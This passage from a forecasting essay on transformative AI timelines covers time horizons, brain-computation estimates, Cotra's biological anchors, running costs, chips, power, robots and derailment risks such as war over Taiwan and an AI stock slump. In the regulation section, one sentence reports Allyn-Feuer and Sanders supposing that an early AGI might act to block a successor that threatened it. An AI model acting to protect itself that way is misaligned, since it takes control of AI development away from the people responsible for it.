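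The 80% threshold makes these figures very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. The Mythos preview's fitted curve gave it an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If 15% of the tasks were impossible because of unclear instructions or broken tools, the same model's horizon would fall to 37 minutes, and if 19% were impossible, it would fall below six minutes, with no change in the model's ability. Naam adjusted for such failures, which is why his 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own figure, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

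The trend may also be distorted, because people probably give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of every length. Redwood Research earlier estimated that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are a third to half as long as on METR's, which implies a far smaller gap than Naam's. But that estimate used a 50% success rate, so impossible tasks would affect it much less.

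METR also acknowledges that its index might overstate Anthropic's progress because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR says the index might also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. For instance, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun to improve much faster, even while AI has been credited with solving famous problems.

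Naam's figures and METR's conclusion can both be right. An assistant that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks can still save a researcher several hours a day if she checks its work and decides what to do next. Most of the acceleration METR found came from this kind of help. The short horizons are evidence against AI soon running long research projects without her, and the AI Futures Project's dates for a SAR and TED-AI depend on that happening.

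### Measurements that would separate the views

The most useful figure would be Anthropic's rate of algorithmic progress, which the company redacted. If it published how much computation it needed each quarter to reach the same level of ability, along with its research staff, its computers for experiments and its spending on AI agents, economists could estimate how much each input contributes. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress will slow when spending grows more slowly. If AI's growing ability is the main cause, progress should stay fast even when the number of people and computers grows at the old rate. In a self-reinforcing loop, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last, without a matching increase in computers.

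To test Naam's claim, a company could choose a few hundred real research tasks at random, record how long experts take to do them, and give the same tasks to each new model. Keeping the tasks fixed would prevent people's growing ambitions from hiding an improvement. The company could also withhold its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month and compare how much useful research they and the other teams finished. This would measure AI's help directly and avoid the biases of an emoji poll, but a company in a close race might not want to slow down half its researchers.

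Outsiders can look for effects in public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published a note for METR on whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had become more frequent since language models arrived. Algorithms are the most relevant to AI development, but companies now keep many of their best ones secret, so a public count could miss an acceleration that has already begun.

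## Hardware: running costs, chips, power and robots

Faster AI research would bring better software, but companies would still need enough chips and electricity to run it, and running it would have to cost less than the people it replaces. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought these requirements were the most likely to prevent transformative AGI. They gave their lowest probability, 16%, to running costs falling below $25 an hour. That estimate depends on how much computation an AI needs to do a person's work. Nobody had built such an AI by 2023, so they started from the computation done by the human brain.

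### The brain as a yardstick

Computing speed is usually given in FLOPS, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer does per second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating how many FLOPS would match the brain, and consulted more than 30 experts. The first is to count brain cells and estimate how much each computes. The second is to examine computer programs that do the same job as some part of the brain. The third is to work from the energy the brain uses, because physics sets a minimum energy needed to erase information. The fourth is to compare the flow of signals in brains and computers.

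Carlsmith, working for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOPS below 10%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. They took as their baseline a simpler estimate by Ajeya Cotra. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between cells, each carries a signal about once a second, and Cotra counted each signal as one operation. She then allowed a further factor of ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made two corrections:

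(10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶) × 1,000 × 100 = 10²⁰ to 10²¹

The factor of 1,000 accounts for the complexity of brain cells. In one experiment, researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single cell. The factor of 100 accounts for how often a cell can fire, which is about 100 times a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the cell computes whether to fire at each of those opportunities, even when it stays silent.

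The two estimates partly answer different questions. Carlsmith asked how much computation is enough to do what people do, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked how much the brain performs. A pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation, and a lot of what happens inside a brain cell may be unnecessary for doing what people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this and used the brain's computation only as the middle of a very wide range.

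They assumed that Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS and cost $2.50 an hour to rent at scale. At that price, a brain's worth of computation cost $2.50 an hour by Carlsmith's figure and between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour by theirs.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used the brain to forecast when AI would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25, as she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

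She first estimated how much computation it would take to *train* such an AI. Her low estimate was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, which at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for 30 years (about a billion seconds) is 10²⁴ operations. Her high estimate was all the computation done by animal brains over the whole of evolution, which is more than a trillion times as much. Her other estimates fell in between and were for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size. They varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan. She called all these estimates "anchors" and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

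She then forecast the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year:

affordable computation = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

The probability for a given year is the total weight of the requirements that companies can afford by then. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to requirements of 10²⁶, 10³⁰, 10³⁴, 10³⁸ and 10⁴² operations. Her probability is 40% once companies can afford 10³⁰ operations and 60% once they can afford 10³⁴.

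In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 her own median was about 2040. Her main reason for the change was that AI might not need to do nearly all scientific work to transform the world. It might only need to automate AI research, because the better AI that resulted could do the rest.

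The model's largest error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that matching a 2012 program took 44 times less computation in 2019. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She also wrote that she had researched this part of the model least.

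In total, she expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When a reviewer put the newer growth figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

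The brain estimate matters much less to the date. A 100,000-fold disagreement, like the one between Carlsmith's estimate and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, shifts the date by about nine years at Cotra's original growth rate and only five at the later one. The result is also less certain than the model made it look. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates, and the model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

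In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to find plausible limits for the date, which seems a fair use for it. Forecasters who want a precise date have mostly turned to evidence from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues, for example, describe an earlier version of their model that set its computing requirements from time horizons. Cotra has also turned to evidence from AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out the full automation of AI research that year, though she gave it only about a 10% chance.

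### How the running-cost step reaches 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the brain estimate to running an AI instead of training one. If it needs F FLOPS, and chips give k times as much computation per dollar as in 2023, then

cost per hour = $2.50 × F / (10¹⁵ × k)

They were very unsure about F, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from at most 1/100,000 of the brain's computation to at least 10,000 times as much. They were more confident about k. Computation per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. At that rate, computation would be roughly 38 times cheaper after 15 years, which would leave five years to build the machines. They gave a 98% chance of at least a tenfold improvement, 48% for a hundredfold, 8% for a thousandfold and 2% for ten-thousandfold.

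The table reconstructs their result. Each level of computation has a 10% chance of being the right one.

| FLOPS needed | Improvement in chips needed | Chance of that improvement | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | more than 10,000-fold | – | 0% |
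| Total | | | 15.6% |

These improvements cut the cost of computation to about $2.50 an hour, well below the limit. If the improvement were ten times smaller, computation alone would cost about $25 an hour, leaving nothing for training or a robot body. Counting those borderline cases as successes would raise the total to 25%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were especially doubtful about better chips because of electricity use. They calculated that a million H100s, enough to match the top of their range of estimates for the brain's computation, would use $100,000 of electricity an hour. Transistors also need a minimum voltage change to switch on and off cleanly at room temperature, and no new material for ordinary transistors removes that limit. They were therefore almost certain that any affordable AGI by 2043 would use far less computation than the brain.

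The table shows how much the step's probability depends on where the range is centred. If the same wide range were centred on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPS, the probability would be about 66%, though the ten-step total would still be only 1.6%.

### Three dollars and sixty cents an hour

Take a model that writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at a price of $20 per million tokens. It produces 180,000 tokens an hour, so an hour of its output costs

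180,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $3.60

A language model that uses a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, with about two operations per parameter, runs at 10¹⁴ FLOPS when it produces about 50 tokens per second. That is a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate for the brain, and a hundredth of the lowest level they considered separately. Models can now do many software tasks that take a skilled person hours, so that kind of work clearly doesn't require a brain's worth of computation.

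But $3.60 is the price of an hour of text, which isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work. The model can't do most jobs from start to finish at any price. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast overview from 80,000 Hours, includes AI's continuing difficulty running a business among its main pieces of evidence. A model that could run a business might need far more computation.

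Agents can also cost much more than a single stream of text. Seven copies working at once would cost $25.20 an hour. An agent on a long job also has to process a growing record of what it has done. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the wait for the first word grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait. For two Claude models, it grows almost in proportion to the length.

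The comparison can also make AI look too expensive. If a model takes ten minutes to do a task that takes a person three hours, the model costs 60 cents, while a person paid $25 an hour costs $75.

### The cost of a finished task

What an employer cares about is the cost of getting a task done properly. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, then on average

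cost per completed task = (a + v) / q

Suppose the model takes half an hour to attempt the three-hour task, at $1.80, and a person takes another half an hour to check the result, at $12.50. If half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $28.60 on average, far less than the $75 for a person to do it. If only 10% succeed, it costs $143. Most of that is for checking, so the task would still cost $125 if the tokens were free.

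An AI's success rate affects what it costs to use. METR's test suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. For the other ten, a user might have to pay for several attempts and then recognise the good one. An automatic test makes that easy in programming, but a manager may not find out for months whether a plan was any good. Sometimes more attempts hardly help, as in METR's NanoGPT experiment, where the agents stopped being worth their cost after a few thousand dollars of spending.

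The price of a *given* level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score has dropped 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Even at the slowest rate, costs would fall 100,000-fold in a little over five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a reduction of about that size was unlikely by 2043. The trend doesn't show what a system nobody has built yet will cost at first, but it suggests that an expensive one wouldn't stay expensive for long.

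If models kept improving only by doing more computation per task, that would push up the cost of running them. 80,000 Hours argues that this "inference scaling" turned out to be less important than people had believed. If that's right, a model that can do most jobs may not cost vastly more to run than today's models.

The 16% now looks too low. Giving a 50% chance to 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less, and spreading the rest evenly over the higher levels, would raise it to 52% without changing the essay's assumptions about chips. That weighting is only an illustration, but 10% seems hard to defend for a level that today's models probably don't reach. The remaining doubt is mostly about software, and whether it can learn the rest of human work.

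### Enough chips and electricity

An AI that is cheap to run could still be too scarce to do much of the world's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that companies would build enough chip factories and power plants. They considered seven possible levels of need, treated them as equally likely, and guessed the chance of meeting each. Factories make AI chips on silicon discs called wafers, each holding about 50 large chips.

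| Wafers needed | Power needed | Chance of getting both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 gigawatt | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 gigawatts | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 gigawatts | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 gigawatts | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 gigawatts | below 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 gigawatts | below 1% |

The industry has already reached the power level in the third row. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by July they were drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses.

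Chip production has grown quickly too. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. If 50 TPUs fit on a wafer, that is 16,000 wafers in three months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023.

They also calculated how many H100s it would take to do a tenth of the world's work. The next table shows when the world would have that much computing power, starting from the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that the total grows at the same rate, except in the last column, which uses a much slower one.

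| FLOPS per AI worker | H100s needed | If the total grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2 billion | 2031 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁷ | 20 billion | 2033 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁸ | 200 billion | 2036 | 2049 |

Most of these dates fall before the contest's deadline, but the calculation assumes that all the chips do this work and have enough power. At January 2026 efficiency, even 2 billion H100s' worth of chips would need about 1,300 gigawatts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put total US electricity output at about 500 gigawatts. If chips became ten times as efficient, they would need 130 gigawatts, which is still large but much more realistic.

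Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. In May 2026 it found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortage can keep prices high even while costs fall. Newer hardware is helping, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

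Money could become the tightest limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, and this spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $640 billion a year by autumn 2028 and over $2.5 trillion a year by autumn 2029. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to invest more in the third quarter than the cash their businesses generated. They can borrow the difference for a while, but eventually revenue from AI has to pay for its expansion, and investment could slump before then.

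Independent estimates suggest that training compute can keep growing until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined limits from electricity, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays within very large training runs. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 400 times the largest known run, would probably be feasible by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that training an AGI far more efficient than the brain would take 10²⁷ to 10³² operations, so a run of that size could be enough or several hundred times too small.

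Powering a single training run looks easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared. They worried that it might require 10 to 100 gigawatts in one region. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. By comparison, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which cost $35 billion, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's projection that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, and that power is a likelier obstacle than chips or capital. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* adds that power is easier to find for running models, because companies can spread that work over many places.

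Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names chip or energy shortages, a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation as the most credible reasons growth might slow before 2030. Nobody has comparable evidence for 2030 to 2043, when the size of the economy would limit growth at today's rates.

It's hard to say whether 46% is too low. Even big increases in the table's chances, to 95% for a million wafers, 80% for 10 million and 25% for 100 million, would raise the average only to 57%, because nobody could meet the highest levels of need in time. Companies can almost certainly build enough chips if AI workers need no more computation than today's models, but it could take until well after 2043 if they need a thousand times more.

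### Robots

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of cheap, capable robots at 60%. They imagined AI doing a tenth of the world's work and needing robots for 80% of that, so the robots would work about 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasted 20,000 hours, factories would have to make 40 million a year. A $200,000 robot body would add $10 to the cost of each hour of work.

The price looked achievable even in 2023. Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged Spot for $75,000, and Tesla hoped to sell its humanoid Optimus for as little as $20,000, or $1 an hour if it lasted 20,000 hours. But Tesla hadn't finished Optimus, and a humanoid with good hands is much more complicated than Spot.

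Production could be harder. Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million a year. To get from 100,000 robots a year to 40 million, factories would have to double their output between eight and nine times. If they started at the beginning of 2027 and had 16 years, each doubling could take 22 months. If nobody had a robot worth making until 2036 and the end date stayed the same, each doubling would have to take less than ten months. In April 2026 Epoch AI published its own study of how fast production could grow, which considered factory construction and the supply of components for humanoids, robotic arms, drones and other machines.

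None of this shows that the robots would be good enough, since factories could build millions that still can't fix a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI's progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about such jobs, because a robot can't attempt a repair thousands of times and keep the best result. The 60% estimate is therefore about as uncertain as it was in 2023.

It also matters only to forecasts of milestones that include physical work, such as transformative AGI and HLMI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders told readers to set this step's probability to 100% if they thought robots were unnecessary.

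They considered robots necessary partly because few jobs are both entirely on a computer and paid more than $25 an hour. In this argument, they assumed that AI would cost close to the $25 limit. An AI that could do the work for $3.60 an hour would also cost less than many people in low-paid desk jobs, so it could change the economy a great deal before good robots existed, although builders, nurses and cleaners would still have most of their work.

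## War, depression, pandemics and regulation

Transformative AI could arrive late even if researchers solve the remaining software problems and companies can afford the chips and robots. A war could close the factories that make AI chips, investors could stop paying for data centres, or governments could forbid companies to train more capable models. Such an event would make a forecast wrong if it delayed the technology past the forecast date.

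### Three ways to treat disruption

Forecasters can multiply their estimates by the chance of avoiding disruption, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, or assume there will be none. ESPAI told respondents to assume no disruption when forecasting HLMI. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but make no such assumption about an invasion or a stock-market crash. XPT and LEAP panelists decide for themselves how much to lower their forecasts to account for disruption.

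The forecasts are hard to compare because they treat disruptions differently. ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI assumes an undisturbed world, while the LEAP experts' roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 accounts for any disruptions they expect. A panelist may give a late date because they doubt the technology or because they expect a war, and the date alone doesn't show which.

By a rough calculation, the assumption seems to explain only a little of the difference. Suppose that, without a delay, HLMI would have the same chance of arriving every year and a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Adding a 30% chance of a ten-year delay moves the 50% date to about 2045. LEAP's experts don't reach 50% until the 2050s.

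ESPAI's instruction is also vague about regulation. Some respondents may have counted a ban on large training runs as a disruption to science, while others may have allowed for one in their dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 1.1% without derailments is more comparable with ESPAI's results than their 0.4% estimate.

### Where the five estimates come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated some of their derailment figures and guessed others.

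| Cause | Chance of a severe event in about 20 years | Chance that it pushes arrival past the deadline | Chance of derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | – | – | 30% |
| Delay caused by AI | – | – | 10% |
| War | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic | about 18% | about 28% (implied) | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% to 6% | – | 5% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The chance of avoiding all of them is

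0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" counts one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance of another in twenty years. It assumes that half of such depressions would delay transformative AGI past 2043, so it puts the chance of a delay at 5%. One event is very little to estimate from, but doubling the 5% to 10% would lower the paper's final forecast only from 0.40% to 0.38%.

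War affects the result much more. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At the same rate, the chance within fifteen years is 36% (1 − 0.86³). In May 2023 forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion a 40% chance by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but raised their estimate to 40% because they thought a country might attack if a rival was about to build AGI.

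This last adjustment may have been small, though they described it as substantial. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), and the adjustment would be three percentage points. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be 30%, and the adjustment would be ten points.

The natural pandemic figure starts from a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak like the Spanish flu, which killed about 1% of humanity. That gives an 18% chance of at least one over twenty years. They estimate that most such outbreaks would not derail AI, because vaccines might come quickly or the delay might be short. For engineered pandemics, they found forecasts of 2% to 6% and chose 5% because better AI and biotechnology could make an attack easier.

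The 30% for regulation and the 10% for AI-caused delay are guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that societies have held back nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of human embryos. If many people came to believe that AGI could destroy humanity, they might hold it back too. An early AGI might also advise people to stop, or act to block a successor that threatened it.

The odds of derailment depend on the deadline as well as the events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all the derailments at about 72% if the deadline is 2100 instead of 2043. Far more can go wrong in 77 years than in twenty, but they argue that a war in the 2030s could delay AGI by decades and still leave time for it to arrive this century.

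### A shock as a delay

Let F(Y) be the chance that the technology arrives by year Y if nothing disrupts it. If there is a chance q of a shock that delays it by d years, the chance of arrival by year Y becomes

P(Y) = (1 − q)F(Y) + qF(Y − d)

The same formula can be written as

P(Y) = F(Y) − q[F(Y) − F(Y − d)]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the technology would have arrived in the last d years before the deadline. The delay can make only those arrivals miss the deadline, because earlier ones would still come before it.

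Three invented forecasters all see a 30% chance of a five-year delay, but their probability curves for the arrival of transformative AI differ. Ben's is broad, with two percentage points in every year from 2027 onwards. Clara's is narrow and early, with 20 points in each year from 2028 to 2032. Dev's is just as narrow but later, with 20 points in each year from 2039 to 2043.

| Forecaster | Before 2038, undisrupted | Before 2043, undisrupted | Before 2043, with the risk of delay |
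|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 22% | 32% | 29% |
| Clara | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dev | 0% | 80% | 56% |

Multiplying a forecast by 70%, the chance of no shock, gives the right answer only for Dev. It would lower Ben's forecast to 22%, which is too low because most of the arrivals he expects before 2043 would still come before then after a five-year delay. The risk of a shock does not change Clara's forecast for 2043, but it would lower her forecast for the start of 2031 from 60% to 42%. When a curve is narrow, a delay has little effect unless the deadline is close to the predicted dates, where the effect is large.

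Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay arrival past the 2043 deadline, which together make a 30% chance of derailment. The 75% depends on their belief that arrival by 2043 would come near the end of the period. On Ben's curve, a five-year delay would push only 31% of those arrivals past the deadline (10 of his 32 percentage points). With the same 40% chance of war, the chance of derailment would be about 12%.

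People who expect arrival soon also have less time in which a shock could happen. A 30% risk spread evenly over twenty years is about 5% over three:

1 − 0.7^(3/20) ≈ 5%

A shorter forecast leaves less time to recover from a delay, though, so even a brief war could matter. If every severe war counted as a derailment, the 40% chance over twenty years would become 7% over three years and 3% over fourteen months. That 3% would lower a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 only to about 48.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders told readers who expect AGI within five or ten years that they might want to reduce the derailment figures substantially.

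Spreading the risk evenly across years is reasonable for natural pandemics. It's less reasonable for wars and laws that AI provokes, which would probably come when AGI looked close. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should put much of that risk in 2027 rather than the 2030s.

### War over Taiwan

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered an invasion of Taiwan the war most likely to derail AI development. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, and when they wrote, its largest chipmaker, TSMC, made all the leading AI chips. TSMC's chairman had said that an invasion would make its factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Even a quick and bloodless conquest could therefore stop production, especially if other countries responded with sanctions.

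Other countries couldn't easily replace the factories. The historian Chris Miller explains in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* that no country, including the United States and China, is close to making advanced chips without foreign help. In July 2026, Institut Montaigne's *EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* listed military tension in the Taiwan Strait and the spread of export controls among the severe threats to Europe's supply.

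Forecasters give a low probability to a Chinese attack on Taiwan in any one year. In December 2025, the crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was 1% that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. The Stimson Center left Taiwan off its *Top Ten Global Risks* for 2026 because it judged that tensions were unlikely to rise that far after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

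These forecasts are more compatible with the high long-range ones than they seem. A steady 1% chance every six months compounds to 33% over twenty years. The 1% may be rounded, and a true value of 0.5% would give 18% over twenty years, while 1.5% would give 45%. A crowd's forecast for the next six months is too coarse to determine the risk by 2043, but it suggests that war is unlikely to interrupt progress before 2028.

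*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a fight over AI, but that it could easily start before either government takes AGI very seriously. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, points to China's specialised landing barges, its exercises with civilian ferries, and drills around the island that it could quickly turn into a blockade. The argument matters more to people who expect AGI in the 2030s than to those who expect it in 2027.

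### From fewer chips to lost years

If chip production stopped, companies would still have the chips they had already bought, but their computing power would stop growing. How much this would delay AI depends on how closely AI progress is tied to growth in computing power.

A simple answer comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observed that time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, as did the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training. In their model, a longer horizon requires more training computation or better algorithms, and finding better algorithms requires computers for experiments. Both routes depend on computing power, so

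future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If computing power doubles half as often, the horizon also doubles half as often. Suppose a war slows the growth of computing power to a quarter of its normal rate for four years, and growth then returns to normal. Those four years would bring one normal year of progress, so the delay would be three years.

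A permanent slowdown delays distant goals more than near ones. Extending METR's trend at four months per doubling from April 2026 gave a one-year horizon with 80% success in May 2029. If doublings took eight months from January 2027 onwards, the date would be October 2031, almost two and a half years later. A ten-year horizon would slip by about three and a half years, from July 2030 to early 2034.

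Whitfill and his co-authors applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delays AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033, and delays 80% success at those tasks by seven years. The second delay is longer because the tasks AI can complete with 80% success are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth needed to reach month-long tasks remains when the slowdown starts.

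They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use almost the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. Across about four orders of magnitude of computation, the horizon rose at a fairly similar rate in both families. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top of that range, and they don't consider the test decisive.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that experimental computing power is the only limit on finding better algorithms. This rules out the software-driven acceleration that the AI Futures Project expects. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against leaving out research labour, though nobody knows how well that labour could make up for a real shortage of chips.

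METR's researchers took a middle position in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models now seem to be near that level, so a chip shortage in 2028 might slow progress less than the same shortage would have in 2023.

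AI researchers seem to agree that computing power matters a lot. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing prices would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. All five seemed important to them. But surprisingly many answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

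### Depressions and investment slumps

A depression doesn't necessarily stop invention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that people invented a great deal during the Great Depression. But American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, because a struggling company may invent something and not pay to patent it.

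Even a mild slump can hurt a project with only one funder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the short recession of 1969 may have delayed travel to other planets by decades, because Congress became less willing to pay for missions after the Apollo moon landings. AI has many funders, but the most expensive projects now depend on a few large companies and their lenders.

AI could therefore suffer its own slump without a general depression. The falls in AI stocks in late 2026 are an example of how one might begin. Nvidia's market value peaked at about $5.8 trillion in early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*, and then fell as investors worried about high valuations and the industry's borrowing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, attributes another fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on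 data centres.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over revelations about his private life, and the selling got worse. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026). Nvidia's value fell to about $3 trillion. The board reinstated Huang three days later, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% in a day, then dropped again the next day (The National, *Nvidia sell-off resumes day after historic rally*, 2026).

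Chipmakers' shares fell much further than the market as a whole. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) cites figures from the broker JM Financial showing a US index of chip shares 40.1% below its peak in late November and the S&P 500 only 8.1% below. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled, and JM Financial attributed the fall to higher borrowing costs, political resistance to data centres and doubts about how companies were financing them, not to falling profits.

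Some of this financing is circular. Nvidia supports customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with $55 billion of investments and $111.3 billion of guarantees, according to an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, and those customers use the money to buy its chips. If the customers couldn't find other investors, Nvidia could lose both its sales and its investments. JM Financial compared the risk to the telecoms bust of 1999–2001 and saw OpenAI's smaller, cheaper funding round in November as a first sign of pressure.

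On December 4, the Nasdaq 100 fell another 2.6% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue goals. NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* quotes an economist who thought the AI bubble was deflating, not bursting. It also quotes a strategist who thought construction might slow because capital was getting more expensive and revenue was lagging. US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, but the economy was still growing strongly.

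Falling share prices delay AI only if they lead companies to buy fewer chips, and as of late November companies still planned to buy more. JM Financial reported that the four largest US cloud companies were on course to raise their capital spending by 28%, from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027. New spending guidance was due in late January.

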